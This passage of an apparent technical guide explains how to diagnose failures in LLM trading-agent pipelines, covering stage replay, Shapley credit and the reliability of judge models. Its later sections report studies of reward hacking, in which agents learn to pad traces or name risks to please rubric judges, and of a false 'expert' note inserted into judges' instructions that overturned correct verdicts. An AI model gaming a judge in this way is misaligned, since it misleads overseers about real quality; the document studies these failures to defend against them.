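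Judge models trained on the ALFAgent labels scored 99.7% to 100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that looks only at the words of one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (66% against 48%) but much worse on mistakes the agents made themselves (20% against 55%). A developer who tests a diagnostic tool by planting swapped tickers in good trades could therefore overestimate how well the tool will find an agent's own mistakes.

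### Replacing one stage and rerunning the rest

An evaluator can test a diagnosis by making the proposed correction and seeing what follows. Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded episode with one decision changed. Stage substitution is a form of it that replaces the output of a whole stage:

1. Restore the agent, the account and the market data to their state just before the stage ran.
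2. Replace the stage's output with a reference output, such as a human analyst's reading of the filings.
3. Let the later stages run as usual.
4. Repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.
5. Run the same number of controls with the stage's original output.
6. Compare the average outcomes.

If Rⱼ(x) is the return with seed j and stage output x, and x* is the reference output, the estimated effect over n seeds is

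Δ = (1/n) Σⱼ [Rⱼ(x*) − Rⱼ(x)].

Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

Here is what substitution would show for the three losing agents in the two-stock example. Their behaviour is fixed, so one run of each is enough.

| Agent | Original return | Reference analysis | Reference weights | Reference risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: misreads the filings | −2% | +6% | +6% | −2% |
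| 2: assigns the weight to the wrong stock | −2% | −2% | +6% | −2% |
| 3: sells during a brief dip | −2% | −2% | −2% | +6% |

The test distinguishes all three agents, although their returns are identical. Reference weights repair Agent 1 even though its allocation stage works properly, because they override the earlier misreading. A developer could therefore wrongly blame allocation, and should look for the earliest stage whose substitution restores the return.

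The reference output should use only information that was available at the time. Forecasts based on tomorrow's prices would raise even a faultless agent's return, which would wrongly suggest that its signal stage had failed.

The controls in step 5 matter because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this with 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. For each failure, a diagnosing model chose a step and a replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. The score is the success rate minus the rate after replaying the agent's own action at the same step. The agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time when it continued from a randomly chosen step with nothing changed.

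Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 diagnosing models, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points. The lowest score was an improvement of 32.3 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

One case shows that a failure can be repaired at more than one step. An agent had refunded a customer but sent an incomplete email. Nine models each rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in the control. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded three times, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the successes from three in the control to none.

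Agreeing with other models about the faulty step also doesn't guarantee that a model can repair the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43.

An evaluator without a reference output can have the agent retry a decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent from each step many times and measures how often it still fails. The step that caused the failure is still hard to isolate, because rerunning from an early step also gives the agent new attempts at all the later ones.

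Suppose step 1 is harmless, step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time and causes every failure, and step 3 only carries out the decision. A failed episode fails again 30% of the time when rerun from step 1 or step 2, but every time when rerun from step 3. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 2. He tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

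Restoring the original state exactly can be harder than it seems. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each restored state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence. Adding it made all 24 match the original run.

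The final task results were the same in every case, and no language model was used, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown. Still, an evaluator should check that an unedited replay matches the original run before trusting an edited one.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn against correcting an agent's history without correcting its effects. For example, deleting a mistaken purchase from a trading agent's notes would leave unexplained shares in the agent's account.

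### Trading studies that vary the stages

*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves et al., 2026) tested a trading pipeline by adding stages one at a time. In the first version, analyst agents made the trading decisions themselves. In the second, they passed their reports to a trader agent, which made the decisions. The third added a risk-manager agent that reviewed the trader's choice. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple, Google and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2024.

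Adding the trader greatly reduced the maximum drawdown. Adding the risk manager did not consistently improve returns or reduce risk, so Li and colleagues left it out of their later experiments.

More information didn't always help. Analysts using only market data returned 33.1% with a drawdown of 9.1%. Adding company accounts, news and sentiment lowered the return and increased the drawdown. With the trader added and all sources combined, the return was 13.6% and the drawdown was 5.0%.

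A trading agent can reduce its drawdown by investing less, without making better decisions. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 invest part of the money instead of all of it, the average return fell from 29.6% to 12.5% and the drawdown from 12.1% to 5.0%. Both fell by almost 60%, which is what smaller positions alone would produce. An evaluator would have to compare pipelines with the same amount invested before crediting the trader stage with better judgement.

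Three stocks in one quarter are also a poor test of a risk manager, which may be most useful in rare crashes. Li and colleagues ran a second test on current data in early 2026, which addressed the risk of leaked prices, but it covered the same three stocks for only seven weeks.

The study also compared the decision at each stage with the final trade. The 19 human participants mostly kept their early view, while the language-model agents often changed direction at the last stage. When a decision reverses, a developer knows where to look, although the later decision may be the better one.

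Jia and colleagues kept more of the system fixed. They replayed 119 trading dates from March to August 2026 and tested three versions, all of which used the same rules to select stocks by recent price trends. The first version used no language model. In the second, a news analyst's scores influenced the stock weights, and an economic analyst's scores influenced both the weights and the cash reserve. In the third, the economic analyst's recommendation set the cash reserve directly.

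All three returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. The third did best, but its economic analyst gave the same recommendation, which meant keeping 5% in cash, on 113 of 117 usable dates. A version with no language model that always kept 5% in cash beat the baseline by a similar amount, 3.3 points. The confidence interval for that gain ran from −2.3 to +18.2 points. The apparent benefit of the analysis may have come simply from holding less cash in a rising market.

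The news analyst made nearly all the model calls, about 130 per trading day. Enabling it alone never changed which stocks the system selected and moved no stock's weight by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The selection rules didn't use its scores, and its influence on the weights was tiny by design. Even perfect news analysis would have made almost no difference, so a developer should first change how the system uses it.

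Comparing portfolios revealed effects that the returns were too noisy to show. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between two target portfolios as half the sum of the absolute differences in their weights, including cash. The second version differed from the baseline by more than 1 percentage point on 31 of the 119 dates, and the third on 79. This shows where a stage changes the decision, but not whether the change improves it.

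The replay also reconstructed the paper-trading account poorly. Over the same dates, its original version returned 25.8 percentage points more than the account did, partly because some of the account's orders hadn't filled and some old positions remained. That gap is about eight times the difference between the three versions.

### Two faults that cancel out

Replacing one stage at a time fails for Agent 4 because its two faults, misread filings and a wrong ticker, cancel out. Repairing either one alone turns its 6% gain into a 2% loss, and repairing both brings back the 6% gain.

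The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging what each repair adds over all the orders in which a developer could make the repairs. For n repairs, with v(S) as the return after making the set of repairs S, the value of repair i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. With two repairs, there are only two orders.

| Order of repairs | Change from fixing the reading | Change from fixing the ticker |
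|---|---|---|
| Reading first | −2 − 6 = −8 | 6 − (−2) = +8 |
| Ticker first | 6 − (−2) = +8 | −2 − 6 = −8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Both values must be zero because of two properties of the method, efficiency and symmetry. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to reward agents in a team, lists both properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to the total change, which is zero because the agent earns 6% both before and after the two repairs. Symmetry means that repairs with the same effects, like these two, get the same value, so each value must be zero.

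A repair that never affects the return would also get zero, although each of these repairs moves it by 8 points. The interaction between them makes the difference visible:

v(both) − v(reading) − v(ticker) + v(neither) = 6 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 16.

An evaluator who reports Shapley values should therefore report interactions as well.

The problem is less serious when faults are occasional. Suppose the agent misreads a filing with probability p and, independently, swaps the tickers with probability q. It makes the right trade if neither fault or both occur, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq, and the right trade earns 8 points more than the wrong one. Fixing the reading raises that probability by p(1 − 2q) if the ticker fault remains and by p if the developer has already fixed it. Averaging the two and multiplying by 8 gives

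φ_reading = 8p(1 − q), and similarly φ_ticker = 8q(1 − p).

If each fault occurs 10% of the time, each repair gets credit for 0.72 points. If the agent swaps every ticker, fixing its reading errors gets no credit, no matter how often it misreads.

Return-based credit misses Agent 4's two mistakes because together they led it to the right stock. Both could be found without knowing how the trade turned out. Comparing the agent's analysis with the filings would reveal the misreading, and comparing its order with the target weights would reveal the wrong ticker.

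Testing one repair at a time can also assign too much credit for a failure. In the chipmaker trace, correcting either the misreading or the missed sale would have prevented the failure, so each gets full credit and the total is twice what it should be. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. Shah tested his estimator on an artificial failure that required two faulty steps. It gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a harmless third step almost nothing, for a total close to the correct 0.91.

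Faults may rarely cancel out in other tasks. *VERSE* (2026) reports 780 tests in which researchers inserted two faults into a run that had succeeded. The two faults together made 81% of the runs fail, more than either fault did alone. Faults cancel more easily when an agent has only two choices, because a second reversal restores the original choice.

Computing Shapley values can also require many replays. Five stages give 32 combinations of repairs, so running each combination 50 times would take 1,600 replays. Randomly sampling the repair orders reduces the number of replays but adds error. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that rerunning altered systems becomes computationally demanding and unstable when agents communicate in ordinary language.

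### Obstacles in markets

Canale and Soulis could reproduce every recorded observation exactly because their retailer was a computer program that always responded to the same action in the same way, but a market can't be restored to an earlier state like this.

Replaying a run with one decision corrected is difficult because later decisions depend on earlier ones. If an agent hadn't bought the chipmaker on Monday, it would have had another $10,000 to invest on Tuesday, so a full replay has to rerun every later round. AStockArena's replay avoided these reruns by keeping the agent's other trades wherever it had enough money for them. In Jia and colleagues' system, a later rule let a stock stay in the portfolio after its price trend weakened slightly, so an early purchase could affect which stocks the system selected afterwards. The longer the replay continues, the harder it is to separate the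 effect of the original correction from everything that followed.

An agent's orders can also move prices. Suppose it buys 200,000 shares in a small company and pushes the price from $10.00 to $10.40. If the evaluator replays the day with an order for half as many shares, the replay still uses the recorded price of $10.40, although the smaller order might have raised it only to $10.20. The replay would then overstate the cost of the smaller order and underestimate the benefit of the correction. An order for 40 shares of a large chipmaker would have a negligible effect on the price.

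Other traders may have responded to the original order, and there is no record of what they would have done without it. A simulated market with artificial traders can respond to a changed order, but the result depends on how realistically those traders behave.

Using more random seeds doesn't solve these problems, because every replay uses the same recorded prices. The model may also have more information during the replay than it did originally. Jia and colleagues collected most of their models' responses after the simulated dates.

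A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by replaying a single decision round and comparing the target portfolios before any order reaches the market. The holdings, prices and news are then the same in every version. In the chipmaker example, correcting the reading of the news would change the target weight from 10% to zero. The developer would then know, without estimating how the market would have moved next, that the misreading caused the purchase.

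## Whether process scores can be trusted

Replays take time and computing power, so developers will often use process scores to look for faults instead. Many of these scores come from judge models that follow a written rubric, and a wrong score can lead a developer to repair a stage that already works.

### Four tests

A developer can put a process score through four tests, although a bad score may still pass any one of them.

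| Test | What the developer checks | How a bad score could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several graders give the same trace similar scores | The graders share a mistake |
| Specificity | Damaging one stage lowers its score and barely moves the others | The artificial damage is easier to spot than a real fault |
| Prediction | Better results follow higher scores | Something else, such as a calm market, raises both |
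| Improvement | Acting on the score makes the agent better | Any extra training would have helped |

Scoring agents by the length of their messages would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second. LIVEMACE's process rankings were stable over time, but stability alone isn't enough to pass any of the four tests. The third test requires care when the scores rely on hindsight, because a score that grades decisions using later prices will tend to match returns over the same days automatically.

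### A forecasting system with six scores

At the University of Ottawa, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, ran all four tests on a system that forecasts the next day's price for 20 large American stocks. The system isn't a language-model trader and writes no analysis. Each day it goes through four steps:

1. A detector measures how unusual the market looks and labels the day abnormal if the result exceeds a threshold, τ.
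2. A router chooses a weight, α, for combining two forecasting models, one for normal markets and one for turbulent markets.
3. The system computes its forecast as α × (normal forecast) + (1 − α) × (turbulent forecast).
4. A controller adjusts τ and α in response to recent results.

Three judge models (GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the traces in five-day episodes. They scored each episode from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: market detection, routing, adaptation, risk calibration, strategy coherence and error recovery. The main sample was 200 episodes from 2011 to 2016.

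### Agreement and specificity

Agreement between the three judge models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.74 for risk calibration to 0.85 for market detection. In one episode, the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, rose from 18 to 29, and the system responded a day late. GPT 5.4 gave it 2 for risk calibration, while Gemini gave it 3 and judged the delay acceptable. No human experts graded the traces, so the agreement doesn't establish that the models applied the rubric correctly.

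Al Ridhawi and colleagues tested specificity by corrupting each of 60 episodes in six ways, making 360 altered episodes. The table gives the average drops in GPT 5.4's scores.

| Corruption | Target | Drop in target score | Average drop in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the market label | Market detection | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Favour the wrong forecasting model | Routing | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Freeze the controller | Adaptation | 1.9 | 0.2 |
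| Ignore volatility | Risk calibration | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Insert contradictory actions | Strategy coherence | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Freeze the controller after errors | Error recovery | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The target score fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points and the others by 0.32 on average, which is a clear pass. But some of these faults were very easy to find. Flipping the market label left the detector's measurement and the threshold in the trace, so a single line of code could have caught the contradiction. Risk calibration averaged about 2.7 in unaltered episodes with the same mix of market conditions, so a drop of 1.7 means nearly every corrupted episode got the minimum score of 1. Real faults are usually milder, such as a threshold that is slightly too high.

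The effect of freezing the controller for the whole episode looks too specific to adaptation. The five other scores together fell by only about 1 point, yet freezing the controller only after errors lowered error recovery by 1.6 points, and the whole-episode freeze also covers the period after errors. GPT 5.4 may have marked down adaptation and missed the lack of recovery.

### Prediction of later returns

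The average of GPT 5.4's six scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 trading days. The correlations for single dimensions ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. Risk calibration was the best predictor of drawdown, although the judges agreed about it least.

Market volatility could explain part of the correlation between process scores and Sharpe ratios. The average score was about 3.7 in calm markets, 3.2 in moderately volatile ones and 2.7 in the most volatile. If the system's Sharpe ratio was also lower in volatile markets, the two would be correlated even if the judges responded only to volatility and not to the quality of the decisions. Computing the correlation separately for calm and volatile episodes would help rule this out.

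The judges also saw the system's recent record, because each day's trace included its forecast error over the previous 20 days and how often it had predicted the right direction. A judge could give higher scores to a system with a good record, and if good records tend to continue, those scores would predict later results. An evaluator could check for this by hiding these figures and asking the judges to score the episodes again.

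The correlation of 0.72 is surprisingly high given how noisy short records are. Over 20 trading days, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, and no score can predict that noise. To reach this correlation, the predictable part of the ratio would need a standard deviation of about 3.7. Differences in the quality of the system's decisions are unlikely to have changed its expected Sharpe ratio that much from one week to another. The 200 episodes also provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would, because six years contain only about 75 non-overlapping 20-day periods.

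### Acting on the scores

Al Ridhawi and colleagues then used the scores to retrain the controller. They subtracted a penalty from its usual reward, R, for every dimension that scored below 3:

R′ = R − 0.15 × Σ w_d × max(0, 3 − s_d).

Here s_d is the judges' average score for dimension d, and w_d is that dimension's correlation with later Sharpe ratios. Risk calibration started with a score of 2.1 and had a weight of 0.55, so its penalty was 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.07. Each penalty applied only to the setting most likely to have caused the low score. A low routing score, for example, affected how the controller adjusted α but not τ.

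After three rounds of retraining on data from 2016, they froze the controller and tested it on 2017 to 2025. The average forecast error fell from 0.61% to 0.54%, and the share of correct directions rose from 71% to 74%. A control version with the same amount of extra training but no penalty did significantly worse. Spreading each penalty over both settings was also less effective. It raised the weak scores by 0.9 points instead of 1.3, lowered the others by 0.4, and gave a forecast error of 0.56%.

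This is the best evidence in the study, because the judges had no part in measuring the forecast error. The control rules out extra training as the explanation, but any penalty in volatile weeks might have helped, since the scores were lowest then and the largest gains came in volatile markets. Shuffling the scores among episodes with similar volatility would test this. Doubling the strength of the penalty raised the error on the validation data to 0.63%, which was worse than with no feedback.

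Several of the study's figures are hard to reconcile:

- The forecast errors before and after retraining are the same in the validation years as in the test years, to two decimal places.
- The judges reportedly all gave 3 for error recovery in 82 calm episodes, but GPT 5.4's average for calm episodes is 3.3.
- Predicting no change in price gave an average error of 1.34% in the test years. If the system predicted the direction correctly 74% of the time, regardless of the size of the move, trading on it would earn about 0.48 × 1.34%, or 0.64% a day before costs. That implies a Sharpe ratio above 5, but the reported ratio after retraining is 1.61.

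Forecasts this accurate for heavily traded stocks would normally make an evaluator check for leaked prices. The study's method is a good model for testing other process scores, but its results need replication, preferably on an agent that reads news and places orders.

### What judge models miss

Testing a judge on planted faults can make it look better than it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures this effect in a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program then made 300 faulty copies of these runs, each with a single planted fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. There were six types of fault, with 50 runs for each.

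Mohammadi compared the share of faulty runs that each judge flagged with the share of their fault-free originals that it flagged, because a judge that flags most of the faulty runs may simply flag most runs.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +60 points |
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +16 points |
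| Same model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +83 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

The smallest judge flagged 99% of the faults, but it was useless because it flagged almost everything. The judge given only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, even though it couldn't have detected any of them, because its input was the same with or without the fault.

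The errors a judge catches also depend on what it is told to check. When told to check each step, the larger model caught all 50 cases in which the agent requested the policy for a product that didn't exist. When shown the same steps but asked only about the reply, it caught 32. Even when told to check each step, it mostly missed false promises in the reply. It caught an invented voucher in all 8 cases, but caught only 1 of the 42 cases involving three other invented promises. A trading judge might similarly check every order and overlook a false statement in the closing summary.

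The step-checking judge detected faults more reliably than it classified them. It detected 257 of the 300 faults but gave 74 of those the wrong type. A developer who used such a judge to decide which stage to repair would often pick the wrong one.

The step-checking judge missed natural faults more often than planted ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 cases, and it stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Thirteen failures from one model are a small sample, but they support the same worry about the corrupted episodes in the Ottawa study.

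Judges may also prefer longer traces. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test for this, which adds redundant steps to a correct trace, and another for whether judges notice made-up tool calls. Its reported results cover only ordinary text, where a small Qwen model preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. How often current judges reward padding in trading traces is still unknown.

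Judges of trading agents will usually have to work without a reference answer, and using a larger model as the judge may not make up for that. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores for tool-use plans with a program's scores. On hard requests without a reference answer, every judge's agreement with the program was between 77% and 82%, regardless of model size. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points, while a more structured rubric raised it by up to 6.5 points.

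Using several judges reduces random variation but not mistakes they share. In the Ottawa study, the average of three judges varied 29% to 37% less than any single judge's scores. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from one model and found no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 false promises, and all three answers had missed 32 of them.

### Judges that use tools

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict, by opening files, running code or searching for documents. Such a judge could check an agent's claim that it holds 500 shares against the broker's records, whereas a judge that sees only the agent's report cannot verify it.

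*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes an encouraging early result in which a tool-using judge of coding agents disagreed with the majority of human graders only 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary judge. Later comparisons are less one-sided. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-step judges with three ordinary reasoning models on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage. On one of them, JudgeBench, the best ordinary model scored 67.7% and the best tool-using or multi-step judge scored 66.7%. Judges on these benchmarks choose the better of two written answers, so they have little reason to look for outside evidence.

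A judge can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges access to agents' traces and working environments, then added one false sentence to the judges' instructions. The sentence stated that an expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that it had succeeded or failed, whichever contradicted the judge's own verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had previously got right.

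In one case, an agent had to move 200 records to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived with or without the false note, but it failed the run when the note was present. For the two Claude judges in the study, between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

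In Brown and colleagues' experiments, false notes about failure did more damage than false notes about success on four of five datasets. The experiments didn't cover trading, but telling a judge that an agent lost money could have a similar effect and may make it especially likely to mark down a sound decision. An evaluator can avoid this by hiding returns and earlier verdicts until the judge has recorded its scores.

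### Process scores as rewards

Developers can also train an agent on process scores. Earlier work in mathematics by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. According to Mohammadi's summary, step-level feedback produced better solution checkers. It was also needed to get the steps right, even when the two methods led to similar numbers of wrong final answers.

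Trading is less suited to this approach. A step in a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what happens next, and a grader can often check it. A forecast that a chipmaker's sales will disappoint can't be marked right or wrong on the day the agent makes it, so a judge can check only whether the evidence supports it.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, used that kind of check to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. For each answer, a judge model rated how well the evidence supported the reasoning, how well the reasoning supported the choice of stocks, and how well the evidence supported the choice. The average of the three ratings was a process score, s, between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues combined it with r, the stocks' return over the next ten days relative to a market index:

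- r × (0.5 + s) if r was positive
- r × (2 − s) if r was zero or negative

A 4% gain therefore counted as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with the worst, while a 4% loss counted as −4% or −8%.

Simply multiplying the return r by the process score s would have reduced the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was bad. A 4% loss would count as −4% with a score of 1, but only −0.8% with a score of 0.2. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the process score averaged 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. They concluded that the model had learned to reduce its penalties by reasoning badly. But the model wrote its reasons before it knew the return, so poorly supported choices may instead have lost money more often.

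The table gives results for July to October 2025, averaged over five training runs for the trained models.

| Training reward | Return, China | Process score, China | Return, US | Process score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Return plus 2s | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Return adjusted by s, as above | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

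Training on returns alone cut the process score in half, which shows that a model can become more profitable while its explanations get worse. Including the process score in the reward prevented this but barely changed the return in China. All three trained versions earned less than the untrained model in the US market, which wasn't part of the training data. In that market, the model trained with the adjusted reward earned 2.7 points more than the one trained on returns alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, and that excludes the uncertainty from market luck.

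The model was trained on the same process score that improved. In the US market, that score ended at almost exactly the untrained model's level. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to exploit the judge.

### Learning to write better-looking records

An agent that earns rewards for its trace may learn to write a more convincing trace without making better decisions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

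judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias here means anything the judge rewards other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. Training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias. Suppose the two vary equally and independently among an agent's answers, and the score has no noise. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers, on average half of the amount by which they exceed the agent's mean score will come from bias.

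In the 2026 study *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose, although the passage added nothing to the explanations.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how reward hacking develops during training. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using one judge to give rewards and three others only to check the results. At regular intervals, they measured the share of rubric items newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that the other three all rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.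 With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

The training judge made ordinary mistakes. It gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim. In trading, a rubric might require an agent to name the main risk of a purchase and explain how its position size reflects that risk. If the judge gave full credit for naming the risk alone, an agent could learn to name a risk every time without adjusting its position size.

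One response to this problem is to base more of the score on records the agent doesn't write, such as orders, account balances and the broker's record of its shares, because better wording can't change them. Developers should also require certain figures in every report, so that an agent can't pass by leaving them out. Fixed checks still miss faults their rules don't cover. For example, Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types but no faults of the other two types.

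A second reply is to use a judge that plays no part in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a gap that grows during training suggests that the agent is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

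Held-out judges don't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric for a trading agent could similarly reward discussing every risk without penalising a wrong figure. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such gaps before training.

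A third reply is to keep some scores out of training. A developer might reward an agent for accurate account statements and use coherence only to evaluate the finished agent. A milder version, also described in *RubricArmor*, leaves out a random selection of rubric items at each training step so that the agent doesn't train on a fixed rubric.

A score kept out of training can still become a target if developers use it to choose between versions of an agent. After 50 versions, the winner may be the one that happens to suit the judge best. Adjusting the judge can cause a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was tuned on 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Developers can limit the problem by using the reserved score rarely and on traces that played no part in earlier choices.
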